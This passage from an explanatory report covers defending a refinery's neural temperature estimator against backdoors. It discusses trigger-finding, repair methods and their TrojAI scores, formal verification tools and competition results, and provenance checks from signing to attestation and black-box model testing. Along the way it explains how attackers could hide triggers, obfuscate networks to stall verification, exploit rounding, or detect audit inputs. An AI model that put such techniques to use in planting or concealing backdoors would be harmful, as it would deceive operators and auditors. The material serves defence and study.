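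However, the proof assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attack exercises and the analysis of past incidents. He also tried using an existing trigger inversion tool to propose inputs, then checked whether the backdoored model misbehaved on them. When the trigger contained one or two pieces of text, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight pieces, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

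A refinery's own logs probably contain no triggers until something goes wrong. After an incident they may contain thousands, but the readings from a single event are nearly identical, so an inspector could learn little from them about the trigger's limits. The poisoned training data would be a better source because it contains every trigger the attacker used, but the inspector would still have to work out which temperatures were false.

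### Which attacker each result covers

The undetectability theorems concern an attacker who controls the training or the finished weights. For the heater, that could be the vendor, one of its employees or an intruder who replaces the model file. Kaneko's result concerns someone who can only contribute labelled records, such as a firm that sells datasets or a refinery technician who alters the stored tube temperatures before the vendor receives them. But a vendor can tamper with the records, the training or the weights, so Kaneko's result does not protect a refinery that distrusts its vendor.

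Even some data-only attacks seem to fall outside the proof, which requires the trigger rule to reach the model only through the labels. TrojAI's malware test left every label correct, and the water-network detector had no labels. Both triggers were simple, though, so a defender with examples could probably have learned them. According to Kaneko, every known backdoor of cryptographic strength is inserted through something other than the labels, such as the weights or the random numbers.

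### Repairing a model without finding the fault

If a refinery can't tell whether its model has a backdoor, it could treat every model as though it had one. Reese and colleagues describe several ways to do this, most of which start with fine-tuning, pruning or retraining the model.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training for a while on records that the refinery trusts. Each round changes every weight w according to

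w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the trusted records and η is a small step size. The weakness is in the last factor. If some of the heater network's units output zero on every trusted record and become active only when the trigger appears, changing their weights slightly doesn't change L. The derivative is zero, and fine-tuning leaves them as they were. This fits the result with the robot arms, whose backdoor often survived further training on clean demonstrations.

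Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a vendor can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and doesn't change at all under this kind of training, whatever error measure the buyer uses. An inspector with the weights might notice the lack of change, since an unmodified network would normally change at least a little.

Pruning removes units that seem to do no useful work. An engineer might run a year of trusted records through the heater model's 128 hidden units, find 15 that never became active, and delete them. The estimates for those records would not change, and a backdoor that depended on the 15 units would be gone. But the model may have needed some of those units to handle a lost burner or a stopped oil pump, neither of which happened that year. The engineer can't tell from the refinery's records whether an inactive unit responds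 to a rare emergency or to a trigger. An attacker can also put the backdoor in units that the model needs for ordinary work. Fine-pruning combines the two methods by deleting units and then fine-tuning the rest.

Retraining goes further. In selective amnesia (SEAM), engineers train the model on trusted inputs with random answers until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrain it on the task with a small set of correct answers. Another TrojAI method replaces a classifier's last layer with a fixed symmetrical pattern and fine-tunes everything before it. This method can't be applied directly to the heater's model, which has a single output and no classes.

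The heater's network is small enough that the refinery could retrain it from random weights. This removes anything the vendor put in the weights and takes very little computing. The refinery would need records it trusts and the vendor's training recipe, but little else from the vendor. If the records are poisoned or leave out a fuel, the new model will learn the same backdoor or shortcut.

### How well repairs worked in TrojAI

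TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that a repair removes by the share of accuracy that it keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts ASR from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that was clean to begin with, only the accuracy factor counts.

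Reese and colleagues report these results for image classifiers that read street signs:

| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting signals inside the network | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

(The report also gives the last score as 0.97, but the other figures in the row fit 0.94.) Pruning did the most harm to clean models, leaving them with an accuracy of about 50%. That is a serious drawback for a refinery that plans to repair every model as a precaution, since most are probably clean.

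The two better methods each add a second network instead of repairing the weights. This network monitors the first one's internal signals and either rejects an input or adjusts the signals. The developers trained these extra networks on 288 sign-reading models, half of them with known backdoors, and used 300 clean images as a reference. With reference images from a different domain, attack success after correction rose from 18% to 29%. No comparable collection of backdoored soft sensors seems to exist. The refinery would also have to check the added network.

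Language models were harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and after its repair the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut attack success to about 40%, but the repaired models scored 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

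### Removal with a guarantee

Some theoretical work offers guarantees under certain conditions. The simplest method is smoothing, in which software makes many copies of the current readings, adds small random changes to each, runs the model on them and averages the estimates. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the added noise, provided that the true quantity varies smoothly.

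Suppose the heater's trigger needs five sensors to lie within bands that each cover 1% of the sensor's range, and the software shifts each reading at random by up to 5% of the range either way. A shifted reading stays inside its band about one time in ten, so all five stay inside in only about one in 100,000 shifted copies, and the trigger hardly affects the average output. If each band covers 20% of the range and the readings sit in the middle, every shifted copy still sets off the trigger, so smoothing doesn't help. A vendor that knows how much noise the refinery adds can choose the wider bands. More noise would push readings out of the wider bands too, but would also blur the model's response to real changes.

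Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan later returned to the problem with two other co-authors. Their paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. To count as a success, the result must be essentially the same as a clean model that the defender defines without reference to the vendor's model. The vendor then has almost no influence over individual answers.

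One of their methods applies if the true quantity is close to a linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To get an estimate for the current readings x\*, the software does the following:

1. It picks a random set of ordinary readings x, and a second set x′ on the straight line that starts at x\* and passes through x. It chooses x′ so that, taken alone, x′ also looks like a random ordinary reading.
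2. It asks the vendor's model for estimates at x and x′, but not at x\*.
3. It draws a straight line through the two estimates and reads off the value at x\*.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

If x\* contains the trigger, the model never receives it. The vendor could corrupt the model's answers at some ordinary readings, but a few bad values have little effect on the median, and corrupting many would spoil the model's average accuracy. The software doesn't need access to the weights, so in principle this would work on a sealed device.

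The method has two main conditions. The vendor's model must be accurate on average, which the refinery can check with a modest number of measurements, and the true relationship must be suitably simple, which the refinery generally has to assume. The refinery must also know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The linear theorem assumes they are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, but the heater's readings cluster around a few operating modes, and its tube temperature is at best roughly linear within one of them.

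Errors also grow, because x and x′ tend to lie far from x\*. The basic theorem guarantees an error of at most δ with n inputs only if the model and the linear formula are accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all readings. With ten sensors and a tolerance of 10 degrees, they must be accurate to within 0.05 degrees, which is far finer than a tube thermometer can measure. A refined version reduces the growth somewhat by assuming that the noise in the true values isn't malicious. Another version handles curved relationships that a polynomial describes, but its errors grow much faster.

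Removal may also not be worthwhile for a model this small. A linear formula with ten inputs has only eleven numbers, which the refinery could fit from its own records without a vendor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues accept that removal is worthwhile only if it takes far fewer resources than training a new model, so it is more promising for large models.

The other main method from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues returns a whole clean model rather than one answer at a time. It works for on/off inputs and fairly simple rules, such as short decision trees, but assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely. That isn't true of the water network, which never used most of its pump and valve combinations. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

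### Why a repaired model needs its plant tests again

A repair that changes the weights produces a new model, so the count of failure-free tests goes back to zero, as it does after any retraining. A good fidelity score can't replace those tests, because it measures average accuracy. If upsets account for one reading in 1,000, a repair that ruined every estimate during an upset would lower average accuracy by only 0.1%. Pruning and fine-tuning are especially likely to cause this damage, because both rely on trusted records, which come mostly from normal operation. The new tests should therefore concentrate on lost burners, stopped pumps and coked tubes rather than on more normal operation.

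The repair can also make the firing controller overcorrect. Engineers tuned the controller to the old model, so if the new estimate reacts more strongly to a change in fuel flow, the temperature may swing. Smoothing and the median method do not change the weights, but they query the model many times for each estimate, and a small field device may not finish those queries within a second. A hardware-in-the-loop test would expose both problems.

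If a scan found a candidate trigger, engineers should also replay it on the repaired model. A normal estimate would show that this trigger no longer works, but the model could still respond to another.

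## When can a proof rule out dangerous outputs for every input?

Formal verification can rule out dangerous outputs without anyone having to find a trigger. An engineer states a property, such as "the estimate never falls below the oil temperature", and software tries to prove that the network has this property for every input in a stated range. If the software finds a correct proof, no trigger in that range can break the property, however rare the trigger is and whether someone planted it or training produced it by accident. This includes undetectable backdoors of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

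But the proof covers only the stated property. A model's estimate can be above the oil temperature on every input and still be 40 degrees too low.

### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check on paper. Let p and t be two sensor readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, p + t − 1)

h₂ = max(0, p − t)

y = 0.8h₁ + 0.5h₂

The property to prove is that the output y is never above 1.

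The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity in turn. Both p + t − 1 and p − t lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because 1.3 is only an upper bound. No input produces it, since h₁ reaches 1 only when t is 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when t is 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it treats the two units separately.

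The engineer can recover some of it by splitting the range of t and repeating the calculation on each piece:

| Range of t | Largest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.925 |

The first split, at 0.5, proves the property for the lower half but leaves a bound of 1.05 for the upper half. A second split, at 0.75, replaces that bound with 0.85 and 0.925. The three pieces cover every input and all their bounds are below 1, so the proof is complete. This method doesn't require finding the true maximum, which is 0.8, at p = t = 1.

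Tighter bounds need fewer splits. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ 0.4(p + t) + 0.25(p − t + 1) = 0.65p + 0.15t + 0.25 ≤ 1.05

This improves on 1.3 because part of the t from one unit cancels the t from the other. If the engineer splits the range of t at 0.5 and draws new lines for each half, the bounds are about 0.77 and 0.97, so one split is enough.

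An attacker could add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, p − t − 0.95), and add 20h₃ to the output. This unit stays at zero unless p is very high and t is very low. Only about one random input in 3,300 makes y exceed 1, so a short test could easily miss the change. Splitting can no longer prove the property, because it is now false. The pieces that remain unproven shrink towards the corner p = 1, t = 0, where y is 1.5, and the software can report that corner as a counterexample.

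### From two units to 128

Each of the 128 hidden units in the heater's network either outputs zero or passes on its sum, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations (about 3 × 10³⁸). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case. In practice, good bounds often settle large groups of combinations at once.

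Splitting the inputs soon takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of each of the ten sensors gives 1,024 pieces, and halving each range again gives more than a million. For larger networks, many tools therefore split on the hidden units instead, treating each unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from the University of Illinois and several partner universities. It calculates straight-line bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor and adjusts the lines to tighten them. If the bounds are still too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into smaller cases, drops each one it proves, and continues until none remain or time runs out. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, engineers have been able to run it from MATLAB since release R2026a, which makes it easier to use for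 people who don't specialise in verification.

A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout doesn't show whether the property holds. A vendor could cause one on purpose with a program like Relusplitter, built by researchers at George Mason University, which converts a network into one that gives the same answers but is harder to verify. A network with a cryptographic backdoor that breaks the property should also produce a timeout, because a correct tool can't prove a false property and no efficient search would find the counterexample. The refinery should therefore treat a timeout as a failure to supply the proof.

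### How well the tools perform

Researchers compare these tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved the most questions, with 2,575 proofs and counterexamples (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, solved 2,437, and PyRAT, from CEA-List, solved 2,092.

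*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for thirteen tools on 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92%), PyRAT 2,679 (79%) and NeuralSAT 2,637 (78%). A deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and calculates bounds without splitting solved 46%. The main track grew from 16 sets of questions to 24 in 2026, so these counts aren't comparable with the previous year's.

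The table shows the best result in seven of the sets. Where the time limit varied, it gives the average.

| What the network does | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
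| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Reads traffic signs, with weights of only +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Classifies small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| Classifies large images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, partly because some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to vary. The tools solved 36 questions about the traffic-sign networks, all by finding counterexamples rather than proofs.

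The heater's network, with 4,929 weights and ten inputs, is one of the easier cases. The aircraft-part models are the closest match for a soft sensor, since they estimate one quantity from a history of sensor readings. If the heater's program stores the last 60 readings from each sensor, its 600 inputs fall within the same range. But in many of the aircraft-part questions, only 2 to 16 inputs vary around one recorded case. Other sets, such as the image classifiers, also cover only small changes to a single example. To rule out every trigger, a refinery needs a proof over the whole operating range, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

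### Hidden counterexamples and wrong answers

One set of questions, SoundnessBench, comes close to testing the tools on planted triggers. Some of its networks were built to have counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. Out of 60 questions, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 and Vibecheck to 39, but PyRAT found only 7 and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, found none. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no counterexample exists, and the choice of tool matters a lot.

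The tools can have bugs. In 2026, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers, the older tool nnenum for 58, and α,β-CROWN for one. These counts combine false claims of proof with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how often a tool would approve a bad model. Most questions also have no known answer. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in a set about one type of image network, while the next-best tool reported 123. The set's designers had mostly removed questions with counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose faulty tools.

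Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, although its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system write it over two months. A safety assessor would still want to know who checked the code. A refinery could reduce its dependence on any one program by running two tools that use different methods.

### When the estimate changes the next reading

Each question so far has concerned one set of inputs and one answer. Researchers call this open-loop verification. On the heater, a low estimate makes the controller add fuel, which changes the next readings. To prove that the tubes never overheat, the engineer has to reason about the model, the controller and the heater together. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes this closed-loop problem as often even more difficult than open-loop verification.

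The engineer first needs equations for the process:

dx/dt = F(x, u)

Here x is the state of the heater, such as its metal and oil temperatures, and u is the control action. The software starts with a range of possible states, calculates a range that must contain every state one step later, and repeats.

Small overestimates accumulate from step to step. Suppose a temperature error e shrinks by a tenth at every step, so that the next error is e − 0.1e, and the first error lies between −10 and 10 degrees. After 50 steps, the true error is within about 0.05 degrees of zero. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two e's as unrelated, so it gives a range of −11 to 11 after one step and about −1,174 to 1,174 after 50. Closed-loop tools avoid much of this growth by keeping formulas for how the quantities depend on one another.

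In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four such tools on the same 12 test problems as the year before. In one, a car's cruise controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. Its network has five layers of 20 units and makes ten decisions a second, so the proof has to cover 50 decisions. In another, a controller must keep a swinging weight on a cart within limits for 20 seconds. Both periods are very short compared with the months over which coke builds up in the heater, whose model makes 3,600 estimates an hour.

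For a proof that holds however long the system runs, the engineer instead looks for a Lyapunov function, V(x), which acts like a measure of distance from the desired state. If V decreases at every step from every state in the region where V is below some level c, a system that starts in that region can never leave it. The engineer therefore only needs to check a single step from every state in the region, which an open-loop tool can do.

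The 2026 competition included 80 questions of this kind about a simulated drone. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool solved more than nine. The whole problem had only 275 weights and six inputs. The designers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to the approximation and not directly to a drone.

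A closed-loop proof for the heater would have the same weakness. Its equations would need to cover coke, a slow valve and the heat released by the fuel. If they assumed refinery gas, the proof wouldn't cover the winter when the refinery switches to natural gas. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that current challenges in verifying neural networks include scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express. For reinforcement learning, it adds that correct and useful models of the environment are difficult to produce.

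### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Suppose a network adds 40 to 10,000,000,000 and then subtracts 10,000,000,000. The exact answer is 40, but a chip that uses ordinary 32-bit numbers returns 0 because it rounds 10,000,000,040 to 10,000,000,000. A chip that subtracts the two large numbers before adding 40 returns 40. A dishonest vendor could choose weights that use this rounding to create a 40-degree error that appears on the plant's device but not in the proof.

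Researchers demonstrated this weakness around 2020. Jia and Rinard found inputs that violated properties a verification tool had supposedly proved. Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor that a supposedly complete tool missed because of rounding.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could still violate a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026, the organisers tested every counterexample with fixed software versions. They gave points for counterexamples whose outputs missed the required limit by up to 0.0001, but did not let these overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a limit may still give different results on other setups.

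Some developers account for rounding in the proof itself. PyRAT's developers say their tool does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Others are working on tools that write out each proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The competition's organisers hope to require such checkable proofs eventually.

To protect itself, the refinery can also ask for proof of a limit one degree stricter than it needs, and reject a network with enormous weights, which a temperature estimate has no obvious reason to use. It should verify the version that runs on the device, since conversion often rounds the weights. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues list suitable tools in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). QEBVerif and Aster handle networks with rounded weights, while CBMC and ESBMC are general software verifiers that researchers have applied to neural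 networks.

### What the refinery can prove about its heater

One property that an engineer can write down completely is a lower limit on the estimate:

f(x) ≥ x₃ for every x in B

Here f(x) is the estimated tube temperature and x₃ is the temperature of the oil leaving the heater. B contains every combination of the ten readings in which each reading is within its instrument's range and the fuel flow is at least 20% of its maximum. A current tool has a good chance of finding either a proof or a counterexample for a network this small.

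The first attempt at a proof may well produce a counterexample even if the model has no hidden behaviour. This is because B includes combinations that can't occur in the heater, such as full fuel flow with cold flue gas, and the vendor's training data had no such cases. The engineer can ask the vendor to retrain the model or can remove those combinations from B. Removing them makes the proof easier, but the proof then doesn't cover them, so a trigger could be hidden among them and an intruder could activate it by falsifying sensor signals. The proof also doesn't apply if a broken instrument sends a value outside its range, unless something blocks that value before it reaches the model.

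A line of ordinary code after the network could enforce the same lower limit, so proof is more useful for properties that compare the answers to two different inputs. The refinery could try to prove these three:

| Property for all readings in B | Trigger it excludes | Trigger it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is never below the oil temperature | One that lowers 390 degrees to 340 when the oil is at 350 | One that lowers 430 degrees to 390 |
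| More fuel, with all else equal, never lowers the estimate | One that switches on as fuel flow rises | One that depends only on fuel pressure and oxygen |
| Changing every reading by up to 1% of its range moves the estimate by at most 5 degrees | A 40-degree drop over less than 8% of the range | A 40-degree drop spread over a wider range |

A proof of the second or third property must include two copies of the network. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports this. Models without hidden behaviour may also fail these properties unless the vendor trains for them. In a 2026 test of whether collision-avoidance networks respond in a consistent direction, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 cases.

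All three proofs together would not show that the temperature estimate is right. A model that has learned to estimate tube temperature from fuel flow alone could pass all three and still miss the temperature rise in a coked tube.

The refinery most wants proof that the estimate is always within 10 degrees of the hottest tube's true temperature. Nobody can fully specify this property, because that requires a formula for the true temperature under every condition, including fuels and faults that nobody has thought of. With such a formula, the refinery would hardly need the model. A simulator could stand in for the formula, but the proof would then show only that the model agrees with the simulator. The same ten readings may also correspond to more than one true temperature. If a clean tube at 390 degrees and a coked one at 430 produce identical readings, no model that uses only those readings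 can be within 10 degrees of both.

All these proofs need white-box access, because the software calculates its bounds from the weights. One tool in the competition, SobolBox, works by sending inputs and reading outputs. It can find counterexamples, but its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound" because they depend on samples. A refinery with a sealed device could ask the vendor to give the model file to an independent laboratory, which would run the verification. The proof would apply only to that file, so the refinery would still have to establish that the device runs it.

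## Can the buyer trace where the model came from and confirm it is the one installed?

Every test result and proof applies to one particular file, so the refinery needs to know whether the file installed on the heater's device is the one it checked. It also needs to know who made the file and how, because good test scores are weak evidence about a model with an unknown history.

Each of these questions needs its own evidence. Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, a digital signature shows who approved a file, and training records describe how the model's weights were produced. A refinery can have an exact copy of the file the vendor signed without knowing anything about the data used to train the model.

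### From the training data to the controller

The heater's model goes through six stages, and the chain can break at each of them.

| Stage | How the chain can break | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The vendor adapts a downloaded network that already contains a backdoor | The network's name, version and hash |
| Data | Someone alters the refinery's records or leaves out a fuel | A hash of the dataset and a list of removed records |
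| Training | The vendor changes the objective or chooses the random numbers | A training run that someone else can repeat |
| Conversion | The compiler changes the model while fitting it to the device | The conversion settings and a repeat of the conversion |
| Delivery | An intruder replaces the file | The vendor's signature |
| Update | The device fetches a version that nobody at the refinery tested | A signed statement from the device of what it is running |

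Public models rarely come with evidence for the early stages. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Fewer than 8% had received a "like", so most are probably not products anybody depends on. A refinery that pays a vendor can reasonably ask for more evidence.

### Checking that two files are identical

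A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which software displays as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

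Suppose an intruder changes weight number 3,112 in the heater's network from 0.4127 to 0.4126. The temperature estimate might move by less than a thousandth of a degree, too little for any behavioural test to detect, but the hash would be completely different. However, the refinery can't tell from the hash whether the change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in the file's description changes the hash as completely as inserting a backdoor does.

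The comparison is reliable only if the refinery has the vendor's genuine hash. If the vendor puts the model and its hash on the same download page, an intruder who can replace one can replace both. The refinery should get the hash by another route, such as a signed letter, and compute its own hash of the file its engineers tested.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries similarly recommend that an organisation keep a register of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved (*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026). They also recommend fresh checks before the organisation approves each new version.

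### Checking who approved the file

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a secret key. It works like this:

1. The vendor generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its customers.
2. Signing software computes a hash of every file in the delivery and lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. The software uses the private key to calculate a signature for the manifest.
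4. The refinery's software uses the public key to check the signature, then recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.

The manifest should cover more than the weights. Before a fuel pressure reading reaches the heater's network, for example, the surrounding program multiplies it by a scaling factor from a configuration file. An intruder who changes that factor changes the estimate without changing any weights.

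*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests. A single manifest can cover weights, configuration files and datasets, and the signature is in a separate file, so the model doesn't need repackaging. The chip maker NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

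A thief who steals a long-lived private key can use it for years. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, recommends the project's own alternative. The person or program that trains the model proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a log, so a rogue employee can't release a model in the company's name without leaving an entry, though somebody at the company has to read the log to notice it.

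If a vendor's engineer plants a backdoor before the vendor signs the model, the signature is still valid. It proves that the key holder approved those exact bytes, but doesn't show what the model does. NCSC-NZ likewise notes that hashes and signatures for datasets don't cover changes made before publication. The signature is of some use after an incident, because the vendor can't easily claim that the refinery altered the model.

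### Why conversion makes a new model

The file that runs on the device is often a converted version of the signed file. A small device may store each weight in eight bits instead of 32, which allows only 256 different values. If the weights in one layer of the heater's network lie between −2 and 2, those values are about 0.016 apart, and rounding can change a weight by up to 0.008. The converted network therefore has different weights, a different hash and slightly different estimates. Accuracy figures, scan results and proofs for the original don't automatically apply to it.

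Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could confirm that a converted model came from its stated original. They were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of language models in GGUF, a format for rounded weights. The published information was not enough to repeat the conversion for any of the 198. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but the format has no field for the compiler, processor or arithmetic settings.

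Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Liu and Tsai found that this difference alone changed the stored weights. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections. Using only the published description, they reproduced one. After adding the arithmetic setting and the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of the eight on one common type of processor and five on another.

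Repeating the conversion and getting the same hash is the only way to connect a converted file to the vendor's original. A signature from whoever converted the model doesn't establish that connection, because a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file.

Approximate agreement is much weaker evidence. In one of Liu and Tsai's language models, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random and stay within the differences that legitimate conversions produce. A few carefully chosen changes also passed their statistical test. In the heater's network, 0.2% would be about ten weights, although a figure from a language model may not apply to it.

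The heater's network is small enough to convert quickly, so the refinery can ask for the original file, the converter and its settings, and run the conversion itself. A match with the converted file it received would rule out tampering at this step, but not in the original. Liu and Tsai exclude attacks in which someone designs the original weights so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model, because repeating the conversion would reproduce the harm. The refinery therefore has to run its plant tests and scans on the converted file. It could also use a verification tool to try to prove that the estimates of the original and converted networks never differ by more than a degree.

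### Asking the device what it is running

A correct file on the refinery's server doesn't prove that the heater's device loaded it. With hardware attestation, a protected chip in the device produces a signed statement of what is running:

1. When the device starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before launching it, and the last program does the same for the model file.
2. The chip records these hashes where later software can't erase them.
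3. The refinery sends the device a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
5. The refinery checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions.

The random number prevents the device from replaying an old statement. A dated log of these statements would also show which version was running at any given time. Outsiders can't tell this from the published accounts of the Yokkaichi column.

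Attestation covers only what the device hashes, so it will miss any weights the program downloads an hour after starting unless the device hashes those too. The refinery also has to trust the chip's maker, and somebody with physical access and enough skill may be able to extract the key. Many older field devices have no suitable chip. Like a signature, attestation doesn't show whether a model is safe, so a device running an approved model with a backdoor will still pass.

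Sharif proposes going further in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A chain of signed statements would begin with the training data and end with each answer. For the heater, every temperature would carry a signature identifying the model version that produced it. Sharif writes that no production system does this yet.

### Noticing that a hosted model has changed

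If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the refinery can't compute a hash of it and can only resend the same inputs and compare the outputs. This is fairly easy for the heater's model, because a fixed network gives the same temperature for the same readings every time. When it accepts the service, the refinery could save the temperatures the model gives for 1,000 sets of readings, then resend a few of those sets each day, mixed in with live data. Retraining changes nearly every weight, so resending one set would probably reveal it if the service reports enough decimal places.

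An edit to a few weights is harder to notice. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposes inputs chosen so that even small changes to the weights alter the answer. One measure of an input's sensitivity is

S(v) = Σ (∂f(v, w)/∂wᵢ)²

where f(v, w) is the estimate for readings v and the sum runs over all the weights. If a unit outputs zero for v, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the estimate and add nothing to S. The tester therefore needs a set of inputs that together activate every unit. Choosing them requires a copy of the weights, which *VerIDeep* assumes because its customer uploaded the model in the first place. A refinery without the weights would need an independent laboratory to choose the inputs.

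A provider that recognises the test inputs can send them to the original model and everything else to the modified one. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examines whether the features that make an input sensitive to changes in the model also make it recognisable as a test. Ordinary stored readings are less sensitive but look like normal use. If the vendor leaves the network unchanged but adds a rule around it that acts only on a trigger, neither kind of input will expose the rule.

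Language models are harder to compare because they usually choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model gives different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of answers instead. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from a trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. A simple k counts the positions where they have the same piece of text. Suppose two trusted answers match at 30 positions on average, two answers from the service at 34, and one of each at 27. The result is 30 + 34 − 2 × 27 = 10. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see whether 10 could be chance, software can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count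 how often the result is at least 10.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various changes to a model, using an average of ten answers per question. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The providers may have had innocent reasons, such as rounding the weights to save money, but the result shows that a model offered under a given name may not have the weights released under that name.

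Other results are less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this kind of test caught rounded versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. It also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, so the test may flag a model that nobody has changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests, and none reliably detected eight-bit versions of two of its three models. Its own test did better at detecting hidden instructions that a provider had added to users' questions.

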